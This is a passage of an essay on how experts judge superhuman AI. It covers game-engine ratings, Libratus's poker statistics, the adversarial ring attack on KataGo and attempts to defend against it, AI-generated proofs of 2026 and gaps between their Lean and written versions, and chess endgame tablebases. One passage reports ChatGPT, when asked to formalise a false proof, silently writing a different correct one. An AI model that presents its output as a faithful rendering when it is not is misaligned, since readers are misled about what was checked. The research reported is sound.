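The chain gave KataGo without search a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined in the search), its rating was about 4,500, more than 600 points above any human's. Long chains are unreliable, though. When the researchers rated a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a person, they got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which weaker program they used as the link and how strong they assumed it to be. All these figures also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C.

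### Fields without a contest

Manheim argues that most fields have no substitute of this kind. He points out that in 1970 grandmasters could have graded the moves of chess programs, and their grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the winning moves were no longer always the ones grandmasters would play. Chess programmers did not need the grades because their programs played each other. According to Manheim, those games are how we know that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of people.

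In many other fields, evaluators test a system against answers that people have written. If the best people and the machine both score full marks, as they now do on some contest problems, the test can't show how far ahead the machine is. Manheim makes an exception for mathematics, because rigorous proofs that no human could produce would show that a machine had surpassed people. He considers driving a mixed case. Accident counts show that automated cars are safer than human drivers, but the cars keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

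He concludes that we probably won't know when machines become superhuman in most domains. That seems too strong for driving, where people can identify accidents without judging the driver's skill, and engineers could test faster speeds on a closed track. The argument is strongest where an expert's verdict is the only test available.

A result can reveal skill that onlookers can't follow only if the players agree on who won, play often enough for luck to even out, and learn the results soon enough to change their minds. The winner also has to face opponents varied enough to find its weaknesses. Backgammon rollouts, in which a program plays both sides of a position many times, met the first three conditions within hours but did little to provide varied opponents.

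### How many hands it takes

The number of trials matters most in poker, because a bad player can win for days. The 2017 match between Libratus and four professionals ran to 120,000 hands over 20 days. Communications of the ACM reports that two of the four had helped beat Claudico, an earlier program from the same Carnegie Mellon group, in 2015.

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm say they chose the two-player game because, with more players, opponents can collude and one bad player can make a mediocre one look strong. They also divided $120,000 of the prize money among the four professionals according to how well each did, so all four had a reason to try.

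Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Its winnings totalled $1,766,250 in chips, or just under $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002, which means that if the players were equally skilled, luck would produce a result this lopsided about once in 5,000 matches of this length.

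These two figures imply that luck made the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times the average win. After n hands, the uncertainty in the average is 14/√n. After 1,000 hands that is 0.44, three times Libratus's advantage, and a program exactly this much better than its opponents would be behind about 37 percent of the time. After 10,000 hands it would still be behind about 15 percent of the time. The advantage reaches twice the uncertainty, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously, only after roughly 35,000 hands, far more than anyone could play in an evening.

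The calculation treats the hands as independent and alike, which isn't quite true. Libratus added responses to the professionals' favourite bet sizes overnight, and the professionals also changed their play. The margin is large enough to allow for this.

Even so, the match tested Libratus against only four people. Brown and Sandholm use the term exploitability for how much more a strategy would lose to the worst possible opponent than a perfect strategy would. They could calculate it exactly only in small versions of poker. In one version, a method that recalculated the strategy late in each hand cut exploitability from 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand to under 6. In another, the same method raised it from 41 thousandths to 397. Libratus used a safer method that lowered exploitability in every version they tried. But winning against strong opponents, however many hands they play, does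 not establish an upper limit on what a specially prepared opponent might win.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack the Go system KataGo by playing against fixed copies of it. The attacker had access to KataGo's output for any position but not to its weights.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. A quirk of the rules could explain this, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained again.

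The second attacker won on the board. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one analysed game, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

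This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker was otherwise a very weak player. A version that the researchers put on a public Go server played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it with both colours. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo puts it about 620 points higher than KataGo, while its games against people put it thousands of points lower. The assumption behind the long rating chains, that winning carries over from one opponent to the next, fails here.

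Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, then studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest program, which was based on KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the idea to beat several other leading Go programs.

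KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a likely cause in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's article on the attacks. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from, and what it learns from ordinary fights between large groups carries over poorly to rings. Tesauro warned of this kind of problem in 1995. He thought dice had helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. In games without dice, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow part of the game, and could then settle on a terrible strategy that still worked against itself.

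### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 Wu set a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08 percent at first, to start from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained the attacker and the defender against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The table gives the results for ring attacks. In the rows for defended systems, the attacker had trained further after the defence was in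 place.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo 2022, no defence** | 4,096 | 97% |
| **KataGo 2022, no defence** | 10 million | 72% |
| **KataGo, May 2023** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 65,536 | 27% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
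| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A different ring attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The "gift attack" exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo would needlessly give up two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did less well when KataGo searched more.

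The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that KataGo's type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a secure Go program. The May 2024 network seems to be the latest with published results of this kind, so it is unclear whether KataGo's current networks would still lose.

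### What Go players had recognised

Go players who accepted that KataGo plays better than they do were right. They had good evidence in its results against people and other programs, and despite the attack it still beats everyone in ordinary games. The attack counts against the further claim that KataGo wins because it understands Go more deeply than people, since understanding should carry over to new cases. Beginners learn early why a surrounded group dies. KataGo handles ordinary surrounded groups superbly but often misjudges groups that form a ring, a distinction no human player would make. Anyone who inferred from its victories that it had firmly grasped the general principle was mistaken.

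Experts had plenty of time to notice KataGo's two weaknesses. The program had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. A player who uses KataGo to find better moves has little reason to steer towards positions that neither people nor programs normally reach.

In KataGo's defence, no person has faced a comparable test. The ring attacker trained on about a million games against opponents that could not learn from their losses, and a human champion who couldn't learn from losses might have some absurd weakness too. More search also helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when the researchers allowed it 500,000. But in five harder positions it still chose a losing move after a billion visits,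 and retraining on rings helped only against the kinds of ring it had seen. The comparison with a human champion is fair, because it is hard to be safe from every opponent, but it doesn't explain why KataGo fails at something so elementary.

KataGo's reliability as a judge depends on whether the position resembles those it learned from. Its approval of AlphaGo's move 37 is as credible as before, since that was an opening position with no ring in it. Researchers still use KataGo as a judge. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its estimates of who controls each part of the board to measure the tension in a position, and finds that the measure hardly changes whether KataGo makes 20 visits or 200. That comparison is a sensible check for random error, but it would not detect a blind spot, because the same program supplies every estimate and the test games came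 from KataGo playing itself, where rings seldom occur.

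## Proofs accepted as correct before anyone understands them

A Go engine can only estimate the value of a move, but a computer can sometimes settle a mathematical question for good. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Nobody could follow the computer's work, so mathematicians had to decide what such a proof was worth.

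Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

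The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof from beginning to end, and that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem made mathematics partly an experimental science. His critics replied that long hand calculations are also hard to survey, and that people make more mistakes in them than computers do. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem by checking the whole proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean, but this did not make the proof easier to follow.

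Appel and Haken could at least explain their strategy, because they had devised it. When the computer finished checking some of the AI proofs of 2026, nobody could explain the strategy behind them.

### The unit distance problem

One of that year's first major results was a proof that people did come to understand. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Each grid point away from the edges has four others at distance 1, twelve at distance 5 (because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4²) and 24 at distance √325. Shrinking the grid by a factor equal to the chosen distance, such as five, then puts those pairs one unit apart.

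With the best choice of distance, this method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most specialists believed him. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dated from 1984.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. It was testing the model, a general-purpose system, on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then showed that it can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny in practice, since n has to pass 10^71 before n^0.014 reaches 10, but any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture.

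Sawin and eight other mathematicians explained the proof and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of Erdős's grid can stand for Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which each element takes 2f whole numbers to specify instead of two. These elements form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting them onto a plane gives the points used in the proof.

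In a suitable sequence of such systems, there are at most A^f points, and each has on average at least B^f others at distance 1, where A and B do not depend on f and B is greater than 1. B^f equals A^f raised to the power log B / log A, which is the δ that the disproof needs.

Getting B above 1 requires many elements with absolute value 1. These come from ordinary primes that split into many factors in the larger system, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) among the Gaussian integers. The lattice must also not become too stretched as f grows. Number theorists already knew from work by Golod and Shafarevich how to find systems that stay within such a limit.

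OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew this part of number theory, to check the proof, and he quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The group then simplified it. The model's proof used many ordinary primes at once and had to balance their number against the stretching of the lattice. Sawin saw that a single prime, such as 101, is enough if the argument uses high powers of its factors. The new version takes only a few pages, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, suspects that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. The group also stated one of the two main lemmas more generally than the theorem required, so that others could adapt it.

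Sawin then asked whether the method would work for two related problems, finding the smallest possible number of different distances among n points and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. He found serious obstacles in both, because each prime contributes far less in these problems and cannot make up for the stretching. He could therefore explain why the construction works and where that explanation stops applying, which is good evidence that he understood it.

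### How much of the proof was new

All nine accepted the proof but disagreed about how original it was. Their joint introduction lists earlier uses of the same towers of number systems in coding theory and sphere packing, and names the step to ever larger systems as a new ingredient. Sawin explained that this step was hard to find because any single number system, however large, gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help.

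Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. He warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Arul Shankar credited the model with an original and ingenious idea, but also considered the proof very human.

Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for it as they later spent on the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble them until the model produced an apparent proof. Her claim is hard to test now that they have all seen the answer. Tsimerman's failure counts a little against it, but he worked alone and not for long.

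Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. In this case the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint only settles whether to prove or disprove the conjecture, but it would have helped a great deal because almost everyone believed the conjecture was true. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove it. He guessed that the full series of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on the related problem of distinct distances. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

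On this view, the experts lacked a reason to look much more than they lacked knowledge. Thomas Bloom's reaction suggests the same. He runs a website on Erdős's problems and had put this one on a top-ten list in April, expecting AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within a month. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He asked himself whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes".

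Gowers's first reaction shows how little an expert can learn from an announcement alone. He misheard the news on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He believed a proof would have required a major new idea, so he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning, before he had read either argument, he learned that the model had disproved it and felt relieved.

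### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always remains smooth. OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

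The written proof is well over a hundred pages long, and mathematicians took it seriously largely because it came with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that they were still trying to follow the proof at the end of October, and called the recent papers from AI companies almost impenetrable. Specialists could therefore believe the theorem while having learned little about why it holds.

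A further difficulty by then was that an AI system had produced the Lean code by autoformalisation, which translates ordinary mathematical text into a language that a computer can check. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual process. The system starts with a Lean statement of the theorem and a written proof, and drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide. It revises the draft until Lean accepts it, but Lean never compares the draft with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one.

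A small example makes this clear. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of it, based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so this can't be right. The true factorisation is

p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)²,

which proves the theorem, because a square is never negative and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1. Asked to write the false argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the true factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound. In another test, ChatGPT received a correct proof about matrices and returned a different correct proof.

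Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's written version concerns an unknown function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is a given function F. The lemma bounds the size of that function and its derivatives up to order m, using F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5.

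The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break F down into waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers. In the written proof, a wave contributes at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of waves with frequencies near a given size |k| grows in proportion to |k|, so their combined contribution shrinks roughly like 1/|k|² and the total is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, which makes the sum converge more easily but requires F to have one more derivative.

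This difference is small, because F has derivatives of every order and the Lean proof reaches the theorem without the stronger bound. But the paper states the stronger bound, and the Lean code does not confirm it. The second mismatch is more substantial, because the two versions use different methods to control the fluid's pressure and arrive at bounds that are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen told the newspaper that the code probably contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

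That may well be true, but it means Lean has checked one proof while mathematicians are reading another. If a reader gets stuck on a step in the paper, the code may offer no assurance that the step is correct. Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that the process may offer no confidence at all in the written argument. This seems too strong for Navier–Stokes, where they could still match particular lemmas with pieces of code. The Lean proof gives some support to the paper's overall plan but much less to its individual steps.

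### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, two companies claimed to have overturned a basic assumption of computer science. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition mentions three switches and holds if at least one of them is in its required position. There are 2^n possible settings, or about 10^30 for a hundred switches. The known methods avoided trying them all, but their running time still grew exponentially with n.

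Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, proposed in 1999 that this is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where c is some fixed number above zero. Refuting it would require a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

OpenAI published such a method on 26 October, and Anthropic announced its own a few hours later. The Polish site Geekweek reports, in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* ("Artificial intelligence has overturned a famous hypothesis. Mathematicians are clutching their heads"), that the companies' models had reached nearly identical proofs, both on 16 October. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal Claude model that worked without human input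 and produced 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). The method also counts how many settings satisfy the list, which is a harder problem. The page where the paper appeared is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

Both companies also published Lean proofs. OpenAI's paper again claims a little more than its Lean proof establishes. According to *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* ("OpenAI has published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis") on the Czech site Root.cz, Lean confirmed a limit on the running time that is slightly weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

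More than 800 published papers assume the hypothesis, according to an Anthropic estimate cited by Geekweek. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look, NDTV reported, citing WIRED. Such papers typically show that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem has no fast solution. If the result is correct, their reasoning would still be valid, but they would no longer give a reason to think the other problem is hard.

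Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise a review of both proofs with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. The three gave their reactions in an AFP interview, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Paturi was surprised but did not expect the research built on the hypothesis to disappear. Williams felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result. He said that the same researchers used to solve problems and then verify and explain the solutions, but that AI now seemed to be taking over the solving.

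Two of the organisers proposed the hypothesis and the third did not believe it, so they are unlikely to share a bias for or against the result. Their independence from OpenAI is less clear. AFP calls the review independent, but Geekweek describes Impagliazzo as OpenAI's choice to assess the proof. Geekweek also reports that three outside experts spent ten days making the proof easier to read before OpenAI released it, and that academics criticised the company for choosing its own reviewers.

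The review appears not to have produced a verdict by early December. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), published by the technology site ShiftDelete.Net on 7 November, described the verdict as still pending, and Eurasia Review was still calling the results claims almost a month later. Reviewers are still needed despite the Lean proofs, because stating the theorem in Lean requires defining what an algorithm is and what counts as one step of it. A flaw in those definitions could make the theorem much weaker than it looks.

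### The Yang–Mills proof

The question of definitions is most serious for the third result, which OpenAI announced on the same day in October but at first kept secret. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity, and its predictions are extremely accurate. To solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed a proof of existence but not of the mass gap.

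According to OpenAI's announcement, its models produced a written proof on 9 September, and the Lean version was complete on 16 October. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross. They said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, attacked the secrecy in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) and noted that a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publishing its results had called for immediate release.

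On 10 November the five said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the theorem in the Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code, which is about a million lines long. They held back the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. So they accepted the result based on the Lean check and their own reading of the statement.

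Woit disputed the statement in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, quoting the official description of the problem by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. The description specifically excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish properties of the theory they construct. Such a proof approximates the theory more and more finely and shows that some of the approximations must approach a limit, but shows little about that limit. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a part that closes in on some value, but this fact does not identify the value. Woit maintains that OpenAI proved only weak existence and that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem is therefore untrue.

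A commenter on his earlier post had raised the related worry that a construction could satisfy the general axioms for a quantum theory but turn out to be a complicated way of building a "free" theory, in which particles never interact. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks for recognising Yang–Mills theory.

Lean cannot settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what Jaffe and Witten meant when they posed the problem. Their positions are some evidence against Woit, though not decisive. Jaffe was one of the five physicists on the committee, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone". But Jaffe and Witten also wrote the clause that Woit quotes, and Witten's praise does not address it.

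The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Wood similarly thought that people could have found the unit distance result if enough of them had worked on it.

The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November, after what it called a good deal of controversy. Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills part mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He calls the assessments of the manuscript's two other theories highly incomplete. OpenAI had presented one of these theories as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit objects that it has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, a central part of that model.

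### What Lean leaves to the experts

A statement can go wrong even in a few lines of code. Suppose an author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, including 0. No such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r = 1/(N + 1) does not exist either. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write this in Lean using a standard function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean then takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The code contains no error, but it is about a number that the author's definition failed to specify.

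Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a definition of this kind succeeds, not even one that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Their theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that a program or a person will fail on any particular paper. The practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon checked them too. Meta had counted 56 percent of the statements in one book as translated, but Jack McCarthy could not find any of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successful parts of the algebraic geometry book were exactly those that already existed in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

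Experts found those errors because they could read the statements and compare them with familiar textbooks. This will be harder with Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Readers can rely on Lean to check the steps, but they have to check every definition the final statement depends on.

Experts must also judge whether a result is new and whether it matters, and even a perfect translation can't help with that. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Bloom corrected him at once, explaining that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The mathematics was sound, so a Lean check of those proofs would have succeeded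 and made the manager's claim look stronger.

By November 2026, results were arriving faster than anyone could assess them. On the 23rd, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic have presented proofs of the 47-year-old hypothesis VP ≠ VNP") reports that Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently written checking programs, but that there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Using three checkers protects well against a bug in any one of them, but they cannot detect whether the formal statement being proved was badly chosen.

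The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. In one, it claimed that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. After this series of results, Scott Aaronson, a leading computer scientist, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P differs from NP might not be far off. He could form that opinion from the results themselves. Root.cz reports that many of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. If so, specialists may have one central idea to learn instead of many separate facts.

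Many mathematicians regard the idea as the real aim. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, 25 Fields medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. The Leiden Declaration, from June, warned more narrowly that faulty formal translations are hard to tell from correct proofs. Better autoformalisation could resolve that problem, but it would not address the medallists' warning, which applies even if every verdict is right.

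In October, Bastounis and colleagues made the same point about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They argued that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof would be worth much less than one people could learn from. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified it. He also quotes Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, who had suggested 35 days earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050.

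By Alpöge's account, this proof is comprehensible, at least to him. He chose the approach, which adapts an argument by Stepanov for a simpler version of the problem, but says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The suggestion of Claude's that most astonished him was to chain together about √X copies of a known construction when studying the primes up to X. The argument needs much more mathematics than he had ever imagined, and he expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon.

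## How experts come to understand what they first only accepted

Mathematicians can hope to shorten a difficult proof until people can learn from it, as they did with the unit distance construction. Chess players have had perfect answers to some questions since the 1970s, but they still have no explanation a person could use for parts of those answers.

### Perfect play in the endgame

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built an early tablebase for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64⁴ ways, or about 17 million, which is few enough for a computer to analyse every position. The computer started from positions where the outcome was settled and worked backwards one move at a time, recording how many moves each other position was from the end.

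Textbooks treated the ending of queen against rook as a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, played the side with the queen against Thompson's database. He had fifty moves, because a player can claim a draw when fifty pass without a capture or a pawn move. Perfect play would have won the rook in 31, but the database often moved the rook far away from its king, which textbooks advised against, and Browne could not break down this defence in time. He studied the ending before playing a second game, and this time he captured the rook on his fiftieth move, the last he had.

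The ending of two bishops against a knight was a bigger surprise. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published an analysis of a position near the corner in which the knight seemed to hold out indefinitely, and for more than a century players generally thought the ending was a draw. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops normally win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. They can force the defender out of the corner, but he then heads for another one, and keeping him from settling there takes long, precise manoeuvring. FIDE, the governing body of chess, raised the fifty-move limit for this and a few other endings in the 1980s, then restored it for all of them in 1992.

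Anyone who doubted that the bishops could win could check by playing the knight's side against the chess database, and would lose. But people who followed the bishops' moves often couldn't say what a particular move was for, and they wouldn't have learned that by losing again.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used chess endings to explain why people can learn some things from a machine and not others. A player who memorised the whole database of positions would hardly need to calculate, but five pieces can be arranged in up to 64⁵ ways, about a billion, before allowing for symmetry and illegal positions. Remembering only the rules takes almost no memory, but the player would then have to calculate every line to the end, which is far too much calculation. Michie called the range between these extremes the "human window". Knowledge falls inside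 it if a person can manage both the memory and the calculation needed to use it.

Most of what chess teachers pass on is easy to remember and quick to apply, like "Keep the rook near the king", which is sometimes wrong. TD-Gammon's improvement to the backgammon opening was just as simple, which helps explain why players adopted it within a few years. Nobody has found a short set of rules that captures the whole method for winning with two bishops against a knight, and there may not be one. If there isn't, a cleverer grandmaster would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the ending itself.

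### An evolved circuit and a gravitational-wave detector

Engineers have also had to make sense of designs that no person had devised. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. The program started with random configurations of a reprogrammable chip, tested each one on the chip itself, and kept and recombined the best over several thousand generations. A human designer would normally use a clock signal to time the tones, but this circuit had no clock.

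Thompson could easily measure that the circuit worked, but he could not fully explain how. A few of its cells had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when he disabled them. They apparently influenced neighbouring cells through physical effects that designers usually try to suppress. The configuration also worked less well on another part of the chip. Later analysis explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

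In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published fifty designs for interferometers, instruments that detect gravitational waves by splitting a laser beam, sending the parts along different paths and comparing them when they return. A program had adjusted a large, flexible layout of mirrors, lasers and other parts to make a simulated detector as sensitive as possible. The results looked wrong to the physicists at first because they were cluttered and lacked the symmetry of human designs. After long study, the team could explain one of the odd features, a ring about three kilometres long in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but that nobody had built into a detector. Many of the fifty designs still lack such an explanation.

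The physicists had an advantage over Thompson. Everything in their simulated detector followed from equations they had chosen, so the explanation had to lie in known physics. Thompson's program worked on a real chip and could exploit effects that nobody had written down. But his circuit was shown to work, while the interferometers have passed only a simulated test, which could omit something that matters in a real detector.

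### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

All these explanations came from people studying one result at a time. A more systematic approach is to search a machine for ideas that people lack and then try to teach those ideas to people. The chess program AlphaZero was a promising program to search. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had reported that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. The network might also contain concepts that no human player had.

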